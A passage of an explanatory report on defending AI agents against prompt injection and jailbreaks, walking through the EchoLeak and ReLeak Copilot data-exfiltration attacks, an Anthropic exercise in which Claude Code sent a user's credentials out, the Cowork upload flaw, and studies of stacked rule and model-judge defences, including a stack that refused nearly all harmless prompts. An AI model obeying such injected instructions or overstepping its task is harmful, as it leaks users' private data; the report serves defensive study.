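Google adds fixed rules about outgoing links because it expects detectors to miss some injections. A web address can carry private data, and whoever runs the site receives that data as soon as the agent opens the link. The rules run in ordinary code outside the model and limit which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Chrome similarly restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a related measure that stops Gemini from displaying images from external addresses.

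These rules limit the damage from a successful injection without having to detect it. They could stop the agent from opening an unknown address that contains the details of the manager's invoice, but they would not stop a harmful action on a permitted site, such as ordering the wrong lamp.

A component called Policy Guardian checks commands and file changes against fixed rules first and refers doubtful cases to a language model. Another, the Action Safety Agent, checks actions that would change something on a website or in a connected app. It compares the user's request, the steps so far and the exact details of the proposed action. If the action would have a serious effect, it asks for confirmation, even if the user has told Gemini always to allow that site or tool.

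The Action Safety Agent appears to have more context than Chrome's critic, which could help it judge whether emailing the repair firm was reasonable. But Google does not describe the agent as isolated from web text. If the record of earlier steps contained text from a malicious page, the attacker could try to mislead the agent as well as the planner. Google tested the layers together before launch by planting injections in documents, emails and web pages, but it has not published how many succeeded.

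## Attacks that got through: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code

There are more detailed accounts of attacks that got past Microsoft's and Anthropic's defences. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, used harmful text in an outsider's email. In the attack on Claude Code, the harmful text came from the user, who thought they were helping a colleague.

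### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's emails and files, then giving a language model whatever looks relevant. If an office manager asks about the company's leave policy and a stranger has sent her an email on that subject, Copilot may retrieve that email along with the company's own documents. In the EchoLeak attack, the email contained instructions to find sensitive information and put it in a web address in the answer. The program displaying the answer then contacted that address automatically, which delivered the information to the attacker.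 Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public reports. Three protections failed in turn:

1. **The injection classifier.** Microsoft scanned incoming text for injections, but this email read like a business request to the employee. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it did not mention Copilot or AI at all.
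2. **The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing a link.
3. **The browser rule.** The browser loaded images only from approved domains. One approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data left through that service.

Each protection checked for one form of the attack (typical wording, a familiar link format, an unapproved domain) and let through a different form with the same effect. The classifier missed wording that wasn't typical of an attack, which is the usual weakness of content-based defences. The other two protections were deterministic rules, so rewording alone could not have defeated them. But a gap in a deterministic rule is there every time, so an attacker who finds it can rely on it.

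The researchers could also work on the layers one at a time. Once they got past the classifier and the link filter, they had an attack that needed one click, and getting past the browser rule removed the need for that click. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates would be a poor way to estimate how often an attacker who can do this succeeds.

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft told Fortune the flaw had not affected any customers. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found further problems in May, and then completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. Explaining a new kind of flaw to the right teams caused part of the delay.

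### Would a rule about sources have stopped it?

None of the three protections checked whether an outsider's email should influence an answer drawn from internal files. Gruss considers this the basic design flaw, because agents process trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They recommend that Copilot search internal sources by default, include outside ones only when the user asks for them, and avoid mixing the two. This is an identity-based rule that ordinary code could enforce, and it would have worked however the attacker phrased the email. It would not make Copilot less useful to the manager when she asks about leave. But when she asks for the Hartley invoice, Copilot has to read Hartley's email, so the rule would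 help mainly by keeping internal files out of the same answer.

They also suggest the weaker measure of labelling outside text and instructing the model not to obey it. They tested none of these proposals. Microsoft has reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations, and it now strips some links and images from incoming content.

### Microsoft's layers

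In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft described how it defends its products against indirect prompt injection. It distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails.

| Purpose | Defence | Kind | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent injections | System prompts and Spotlighting | Identity-based, but the model has to respect the marking | Probabilistic |
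| Detect injections | Prompt Shields | Content-based | Probabilistic |
| Limit the damage | Permissions and sensitivity labels on files | Neither | Deterministic |
| Limit the damage | Blocks on known ways for data to leave | Neither | Deterministic |
| Limit the damage | The user's consent | Neither: a person decides | Depends on the user |

Spotlighting can put random delimiters around untrusted text, insert a special character between the words, or encode all of it in a form the model can decode. Prompt Shields is an injection classifier trained on known techniques in several languages, and Microsoft keeps updating it. It also sends alerts to a company's security staff, who can compare them with other signs of an attack. The EchoLeak email got past a classifier of this kind.

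Microsoft says it tries to ensure that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every injection, since nobody yet knows how to detect them deterministically. Companies can label confidential files and stop Copilot from summarising them. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that attackers could use images to extract data, Microsoft blocked that technique and looked for variants, including some untrusted links. Where it can't rule out harm, it asks the user. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. That step would not have helped against EchoLeak, because displaying the answer was enough to send the data. For the longer term, Microsoft points to research on designs such as FIDES, which tracks the source of each value.

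More leaks followed. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes one that needed a single click. The EchoLeak researchers, who now work for Cato Networks, then found three more zero-click attacks, which they called ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that all three began with an email and got past Microsoft's protections against injection. They differed in how the data left:

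- Bing fetched an image from an address that contained the data.
- Copilot created a document with a link, and Microsoft's background services opened the link.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly.

The last of these should have been impossible because, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft had documented that the isolated environment for running code blocked outgoing traffic. In the other two, as in EchoLeak, one of Microsoft's own services delivered the data. Blocking known routes had not kept up with the number of services that could reach the internet.

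Microsoft patched the three flaws between September and November 2026, and Cato knows of no affected customers. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in saying this, but the new attacks show that the same combination of failures could still occur more than a year after EchoLeak.

### A harmful prompt from an honest user

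Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

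A check on the source gave no reason to reject the prompt, because the employee had submitted it through the user's channel and had authority to instruct Claude. The record of origin was correct but incomplete, since it did not trace the prompt back to the email. Marking the text as pasted might not have helped either, because the employee wanted Claude to follow it.

This attack is the pasted instruction from the table of five attacks. The result supports the table's predictions that the identity-based defence misses the instruction and that an intent check has trouble because sending the file is part of the request. The third prediction, that a classifier can stop the attack, looks too optimistic. Anthropic says a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch, and that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

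Anthropic goes further and claims that only limits on Claude's environment can stop such an attack, which may be too strong. A content-based rule that credentials must never leave the company would apply even if the user asked to send them, and Reddy and Gujral recommend scanning an assistant's output for secrets. But a scanner could miss them, because the prompt had Claude encode the file before sending it.

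The 24 successes came from repeating one prompt, so they show that Claude followed that prompt reliably, not that 96% of such prompts would work. Attackers also have to persuade someone to run the prompt. The long history of phishing, including from colleagues' hijacked accounts, suggests that some people would run it.

The same prompt could become an ordinary indirect injection if it reached an agent by another route. When Anthropic's staff discussed it on Slack, someone noted that some of the company's agents read Slack. Those agents would see the prompt as text in a chat message that no user had asked them to run, so a source check could have rejected it. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

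A source check also has to happen before the content takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings during startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it processes those settings.

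### An approved domain and the wrong account

Anthropic's other case involved Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folder the user shares. It also limits outgoing traffic to a list of approved domains, which must include Anthropic's own because the product depends on it.

Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the shared folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to Anthropic's file storage service. The file supplied an access key for the attacker's account, so the uploads went to that account. The outbound check let the traffic through because it verified only that the domain was approved, not whose account would receive the data.

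Unlike the exercise with the employee, this attack used untrusted text. A rule, enforced by code, that files can't give commands could have stopped it. Anthropic instead fixed the route by which data could leave. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the session's own access token, so it rejects requests that use a key from a file.

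The fix adds an identity check to an outbound limit. Anthropic's servers could not have performed the same check, because a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer. Only the virtual machine has the necessary provenance information. Anthropic also draws the broader lesson that approving a domain gives an agent access to everything that domain can do, including functions that the person who approved it never considered. This applies equally to the approved Microsoft service in EchoLeak.

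### One attempt and a hundred

For attacks that do come from untrusted text, Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

The 0.1% success rate is more relevant to an attacker who sends the same kind of email to many people. If 100,000 assistants each read one such email, about 100 attacks would succeed. The 5–6% rate is more relevant to an attacker who wants data from a particular company and can keep revising the attack. A company that looked only at the lower rate would underestimate that attacker's chance of success by a factor of 50 or more.

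Repetition alone could explain the difference:

```
100 independent attempts at 0.1%:   1 − 0.999^100  = 9.5%
100 independent attempts at 0.06%:  1 − 0.9994^100 = 5.8%
```

Since 0.06% rounds to 0.1%, the two published figures are compatible with attackers who tried 100 times and gained nothing from adapting. It is also possible that adapting helped, but that almost every attempt failed in some scenarios. Other tests give much worse results, such as 31% for the newer Claude Sonnet 5 in *BrowseSafe++*, though they used different tasks and attacks.

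Anthropic's models have improved since Opus 4.7, but not in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests as a coding and computer-use agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

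Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the products may do better.

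None of these rates predicts what happens when an honest user submits the harmful text. Claude can resist 99.9% of injections on a benchmark and still send the credentials in 24 of 25 runs, because it is supposed to do what its user asks. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code tests, but some of those were for malware and spying software, which are easier to recognise than one harmful step in a setup routine.

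### Limits on access and outbound traffic

The EchoLeak email had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a browser rule, but there were no comparable barriers to the employee's prompt. Improving either kind of defence against untrusted text would therefore do little in the employee's case. Limits on what an agent can read and where it can send data could help in both cases.

A network block gives the same result whether the instruction came from the user, a stranger or the model's own mistake, and whatever the instruction says, so such limits are neither identity-based nor content-based. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, counts the flaw as another case of the "lethal trifecta". An access limit removes some of the private data such an attack needs, and an outbound limit blocks the channel for sending it out.

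| Case | Limit on access | Limit on outbound traffic |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Would have reduced what Copilot could leak | Would have stopped the leak if no approved service forwarded data |
| Claude Code exercise | Would have kept the credentials out of reach | Would have blocked the upload |
| Claude Cowork | Confined the loss to the shared folder | Failed until it also checked the account |

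For Claude Code, either limit would have been enough. Anthropic has since described a sandbox that lets Claude Code read files and change those in the project folder but blocks network access by default. With those settings, Claude might still have read the credentials but could not have sent them.

EchoLeak is harder to prevent by limiting access, because Copilot's usefulness comes from being able to search everything the employee can. Many employees can also open more than they should. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* attributes this to outdated sharing settings and overly broad group permissions. It also reports a flaw, since fixed, that let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential despite a company's data protection policies, so access limits need testing, as outbound limits do.

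Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker alternative. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%, so users should be able to pay more attention to those that remain. Anthropic also offers a mode in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves commands. The classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions in which Claude oversteps its task, so Anthropic recommends using this mode inside a sandbox.

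Strict limits have drawbacks. A programmer's agent often needs the internet to download software, and every domain the programmer approves may give data another way to leak out. Cowork's virtual machine also kept out the monitoring software that companies use to detect attacks on their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch events inside the machine as they happen.

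## Stacks of language-model defences, measured together

A coding agent may need internet access and broad permissions, so its developers can't rely only on limiting what it can reach. Many also check each action before the agent carries it out, and some stack several checks. An extra check adds little if it misses the same actions as the others. Knight and Leveson found similar shared failures in the missile programs they tested. In 2026, researchers began to measure how much language-model defences overlap in what they miss.

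### One set of rules and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five checks on 1,119 actions an agent might propose, including harmful database commands and password leaks. The dataset labels 560 of these actions as ones to block, 379 as ones to allow and 180 as ones that deserve a warning. Yang assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, so the checks had to catch harmful actions without relying on the agent.

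One check was a set of 174 rules in ordinary code, each looking for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Every check received the action's text but neither the user's request nor a record of where the details came from.

Yang's rules are deterministic, but like the judges they are content-based, because they decide by what an action contains rather than who supplied it. The study therefore compares two ways of checking content, and it can't show how an identity-based defence would combine with either.

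| Pair of checks | Misses by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Opus alone missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. Adding the rules cut this to 7, but adding Haiku cut it only to 29, even though Haiku was more accurate than the rules.

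### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate if each one missed the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. For two layers with miss rates p1 and p2:

```
equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(p1·p2))

Haiku and Opus:   ln(29/560) / ln(59/560)              = 1.32
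rules and Opus:   ln(7/560)  / ln(√(75/560 · 59/560))  = 2.06
```

Two independent layers score exactly 2, and a score above 2 means the layers shared fewer misses than chance would predict. Haiku and Opus together scored about 1.3, while the rules and Opus scored 2.

The lowest possible score is 1 when both layers have the same miss rate, and higher when their miss rates differ. The lowest possible score for the rules and Opus is 1.06, which they would get if the rules missed every attack that Opus missed. The score also does not measure how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks would score 2 but still let a quarter of attacks through.

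The pattern held for the other judges. The rules paired with any one judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13, while pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57. Under a stricter count that treats sending an action to a human for review as a miss, all four judges together were worth 1.65 layers, less than the rules with any single judge.

The 2026 book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* multiplies miss rates in a worked example, but warns that the calculation fails when the layers come from the same model family. It gives the example of an input that fools both a model and a judge from the same provider. Yang's results suggest that changing provider would not help much. A DeepSeek judge, paired with each of the others, scored between 1.31 and 1.43, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

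Giving the judges different information may help more. Yang's judges all read the same text. One of LlamaFirewall's two content checks reads incoming text and the other reads the agent's behaviour, and together they count as about 1.7 layers by the same formula. The two studies used different attacks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### A better layer and an unchanged stack

A check's own miss rate, which developers usually judge it by, can be a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count, but the extra rules stopped no action that any group of three judges had missed. On the dataset about cloud services, all four judges had already caught every harmful action that the new rules caught.

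The original rules added much more than a fourth judge did. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the group's misses the rules would catch and how many the fourth judge would catch. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 misses and the fourth judge caught 22. When a referral to a human counted as a catch, the totals were 31 and 21.

The difference comes mostly from GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and in each case counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that referred the most cases. A company that has nobody to read the referrals should use the figures that count them as misses.

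### How far Yang's result extends

Yang's data had no adaptive attacker. Someone who knew the rules could write a harmful action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it. The attacker could also put text in the action to mislead the judge. A score near 2 on existing actions therefore doesn't show how well the two checks would do against someone who looks for actions that both miss.

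The rules also did badly on unfamiliar material. They missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of two datasets that the project's developers had used to tune or patch them. In the third dataset, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules were not designed for, they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). Even if the rules and a judge failed independently, the rules would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed in that dataset.

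Yang planned formal tests of whether the pairs were close enough to independence, and none showed that they were. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio (where 1 means independence) ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with anything from a clear negative association to a strong positive one.

Combining the three datasets may also have hidden some overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, because most of the rules' misses came from the cloud dataset. Within each dataset, Yang found that the odds of a judge missing an action were 1.7 to 4.0 times higher if the rules had missed it too. These estimates are less favourable than the combined figures, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

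On another team's collection of 558 risky computer commands, every check missed most of the cases. Yang rescaled the scores so that 0 meant maximum overlap and 1 meant independence. The rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. In the main data, under the same strict count, the ranges were 0.86 to 1.10 and 0.08 to 0.33, respectively. The rules still complemented a judge better than a second judge did, but much less well than in the main data.

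The miss and false-alarm rates of individual judges also changed with the test conditions. According to the records, one version of Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round and 76 in another. In the main test, an older version of Opus answered 50 of 112 batches instead of the version Yang had requested. The difference between rule pairs and judge pairs persisted across these changes, so it is better supported than any single judge's error rate. However, the evidence for it comes largely from data and rules developed for Yang's own security product, AgentTrust.

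### Seven defences against jailbreaks

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested attackers who adapt. They studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model give harmful answers that its developer trained it to refuse. They placed seven defences around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. None of the defences uses provenance, and the study does not cover prompt injection. It is useful here mainly because it shows how easily testing defences separately can give the wrong impression of a stack.

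The defences included two filters for unusual text, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, and two probes that read the protected model's internal activations. They also included a system prompt that encouraged refusal and a method that altered characters in several copies of the user's prompt and chose an answer by majority vote.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that researchers often treat as one:

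- Can an attacker get the same harmful request past both defences, using a different prompt for each?
- Do both defences let through the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the whole stack?

The joint-miss formula describes a single prompt that reaches both defences, so results from separate attacks can't simply be plugged into it. One prompt might get a request for malware past a text filter, while a differently worded prompt gets it past the guard model. Both defences have then failed on that request, but neither prompt would necessarily get past both.

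The researchers ran an automated attack on 100 harmful requests, three times against each defence and three times against undefended Vicuna. Without defences, any two runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. Excluding the guard model, correlations between pairs of defences ranged from 0.488 to 0.646.

Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish the correlation for any pair of defences from the correlation between two attacks on an undefended model. The correlation of 0.646 therefore does not by itself show that two defences shared a weakness. It was only 0.026 higher than the result with no defences, and the three estimates behind that result differed by as much as 0.094.

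The defences were not independent. Some harmful answers are easier to get out of Vicuna than others, and this variation accounted for 71% of the average correlation. Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures predicts the same effect. The experiment could not show that the design of any two defences added to the correlation.

The researchers then gave every defence the same 800 attack prompts. Four of the seven defences left Vicuna's answer unchanged at least 770 times. Two of these four blocked nothing, so their failures had a correlation of 1, but only because both were inactive against these prompts. Comparing each defence with the undefended model revealed this inactivity, which the correlation alone would have hidden.

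The guard model blocked so many attacks that it hid what the other six defences contributed, so the researchers also attacked a stack of those six. The strongest of the six let through 64.7% of attacks on its own. When the six were tested separately, 47.3% of attempts succeeded against all of them, but 57.3% succeeded against the stack. The stack therefore improved on its strongest member by 7 percentage points, not the 17 that the separate tests suggested.

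Luck may explain part of this gap. An automated attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so if an attack must succeed in six separate runs, any chance failure counts as protection. The defences also changed what other layers received. In four further tests with only two defences, the pair did no better than the stronger defence alone.

### A strong layer against a different attack

The guard model seemed to be the only defence worth keeping. The main attack, which arranged stock sentences around a harmful request, succeeded in 74% of attempts against undefended Vicuna and 3% of attempts when the guard model was added. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which another language model used Vicuna's answers to rewrite the request. This attack got past the guard model in 19% of attempts.

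Extra effort can't explain the second attack's success against the guard, because it tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. It also did worse than the first against each of the other six defences. The guard flagged the stock sentences as a jailbreak but often classified the rewritten requests as harmless. A company that tested its defences with only the first attack would have greatly overestimated its best layer.

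The stack also refused many harmless prompts. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 without defences and 83 with the stack. When the seven defences were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused with at least one of them. The stack's 83 refusals included 23 prompts that Vicuna had not refused with any single defence. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

Some defences change the prompt or the way the model answers, and these changes can together cause new refusals. Adding up the false alarms from separate tests gives the right total only if no layer changes another layer's input. Spotlighting could cause the same problem in an agent, because its marks change the text the model reads. Developers therefore need to test the assembled system on ordinary work as well as attacks.

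On Llama-2, the stack of seven defences blocked all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless prompt in both sets, so it would have looked perfect if tested only on attacks.

### Agent-Sentry's provenance record and judge

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, combine an identity-based defence with a content-based one. Their system records where each value in a tool call came from and learns from an agent's earlier runs what legitimate behaviour looks like. It checks each consequential action in up to three steps:

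1. A classifier looks at the sequence of tool calls and the sources of the values, without interpreting the text of emails or web pages. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious, allows the action below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upwards.
2. If the probability falls in between, ordinary code compares details such as recipients and account numbers with those from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if it recognises the details and they come from trusted sources.
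3. A language model judges the remaining actions against the user's request. It sees short excerpts of any untrusted text that supplied a value, with an instruction to treat them as data.

Suppose the office manager asks her assistant to pay the bill in a file that contains an account number the assistant has never used. The source is untrusted and the number is new, so the first two steps may not settle the matter. The judge can see that the manager asked for this payment. If the file also contains a command to use a different account, the judge can treat it as a sign of attack.

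In the main test, the classifier's confidence was usually high enough to settle an action, so it decided 96.1% of them. The list of known details settled 0.8%, and the remaining 3.1% went to the judge. The judge's share varied with the agent's work. A shopping agent sent it 15.0% of actions, because the agent often had to use details it found on web pages and the user had not mentioned. When Sequeira and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with simpler rules about provenance, the judge decided 31.0% of actions overall.

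The test replayed 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 runs in which an injection had succeeded. The table shows how the parts of the stack performed separately and together.

| Configuration | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and list of known details | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Judge alone, with tuned instructions | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Judge alone, with untuned instructions | 82.0% | 75.5% |
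| Full system | 96.4% | 96.8% |

The first row leaves out runs that the classifier and list could not decide. Adding the judge mainly reduced false alarms and barely changed the share of attacks blocked. The tuned judge alone did almost as well as the full system, but its results depended heavily on its instructions. Sequeira and colleagues also limit its role because attackers can try to mislead it. The full system is faster, adding an average of 0.07 seconds per run compared with 2.4 seconds for the judge alone.

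### Passing a decision on and giving both checks a veto

In Agent-Sentry, the judge reviews only the actions the classifier is uncertain about, so it can't correct the classifier's confident mistakes, including attacks the classifier wrongly allows.

The published rates allow a rough comparison between Agent-Sentry and a system in which either defence could block an action. The classifier and list missed 3.7% of the attacks they decided, and the tuned judge missed 4.6%. If those misses were independent, about 0.2% of attacks would pass both, compared with 3.2% for Agent-Sentry. But if the two defences also erred independently on legitimate runs, they would block about 8% of them, compared with 3.6% for Agent-Sentry.

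The 0.2% shows what Agent-Sentry may give up in exchange for speed and fewer false alarms. It is not a forecast, because the separate rates are not enough to calculate how many attacks both defences miss. A developer could limit the extra false alarms by letting the judge veto only payments and other actions with serious consequences.

Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to report where values come from, whereas CaMeL tracks this with ordinary code. An injection that misleads the model could therefore affect Agent-Sentry's provenance record. Code checks some of the model's reports, for example by looking in an email for a value that the model attributes to the user. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that such checks only reduce the dependence on the model.

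They also tested three standard ways of presenting an injected command. The share of attacks blocked stayed between 90.8% and 92.3%, which supports the prediction that a defence based on sources is hard to defeat by rewording. However, none of the three was an adaptive attack. The judge is also weak against false facts. Sequeira and colleagues say it won't reliably catch a realistic invoice that contains the attacker's account number, so the false Hartley invoice could still succeed.

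Results on other tasks were weaker. Agent-Sentry's main reported results for AgentDojo and AgentDyn are 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed, but they come from a version fitted to the same runs it was tested on. When fitted and tested on separate runs, that version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. The version with the trained classifier allowed only 69.1% of legitimate runs, because these benchmarks provided too few legitimate examples to learn from.

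### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have both counted how often an identity-based defence and a content-based one miss the same prompt injections and attacked the two defences combined. Yang found no measurement of how one layer's errors relate to another's in the papers on CaMeL, FIDES, Progent or several systems that classify text and actions.

The AuthGraph results suggest that its source check and intent check catch largely different attacks, but the study did not test attacks designed to defeat both.

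*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combines signed messages between agents with a filter on tool output, limits on privileges and a search for unusual behaviour. Together these cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The signatures and the filter mostly guard different routes, so the combined rate is little evidence of what happens when both kinds of defence check the same attack. *INFUSE* tested marks on untrusted text and two guard classifiers with the same five models, but ran each defence separately.

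Researchers could test the combination directly by giving the office manager's assistant one identity-based defence, such as a rule in code that inbox text can't authorise an action, and one content-based defence, such as an intent check. Code should record where each piece of text came from, because otherwise both defences might depend on a model that the attacker's wording could mislead.

Researchers would run the same attacks with neither defence, with each alone and with both. They should also run both defences in a mode that records their verdicts without blocking anything, to see which attacks each one misses when both receive the same input. Comparing these results with those from normal use would show whether one defence changes how the other behaves.

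Researchers would need many attacks of each type to tell whether two defences tend to miss the same ones. If each defence missed 10% of 1,000 attacks, both would be expected to miss 10 of the same attacks if their misses were independent, and 19 if the misses had a correlation of 0.1. With only 100 attacks, the expected numbers would be one and about two, a difference too small to detect. Researchers should report results for open commands, pasted instructions and false facts separately, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend.

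For some attack types, a correlation is unnecessary or impossible to calculate. If both defences always miss the false account number from Hartley's real mailbox, their joint miss rate is 100%, but the correlation is undefined because the results never vary. Very strong defences are similarly hard to assess because they may fail too rarely for researchers to estimate how much their failures overlap. Repeated attacks on the undefended assistant would show how much of the defences' agreement comes from some attacks being easier than others.

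The test should include ordinary email and tasks that require the assistant to use outside information. Researchers could then count the legitimate actions that each defence blocks, those that both block, and any that fail only when the defences run together. They should separately count the actions that the assistant sends to the manager for approval, and report results both for when she catches the attack and for when she approves it.

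Finally, an adaptive attacker would target the two defences together, while other attackers would target each defence alone, all with the same number of attempts and the same feedback. If attacks on the pair succeeded as often as attacks on the stronger defence alone, the weaker defence would have added no protection in that test. The researchers should use several attack methods, because the guard model's performance differed so much between two methods.

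The attacks also need to run for long enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one defence leaked secrets in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds of attacks, but in 3.8% over 277 rounds. Its results also give a reason to record the damage as well as the success rate. A stack of defences that relied on the model still leaked information, but its worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those defences alone. An output filter alone stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks.

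A test of the two defences together must let the attacker change the route as well as the wording. A rule in code will reject a command from the inbox however many times the attacker rewrites it, so a test limited to such commands would make the pair look very strong. An attacker with more freedom might persuade the manager to paste the command herself, or replace the command with a false claim that both defences accept.
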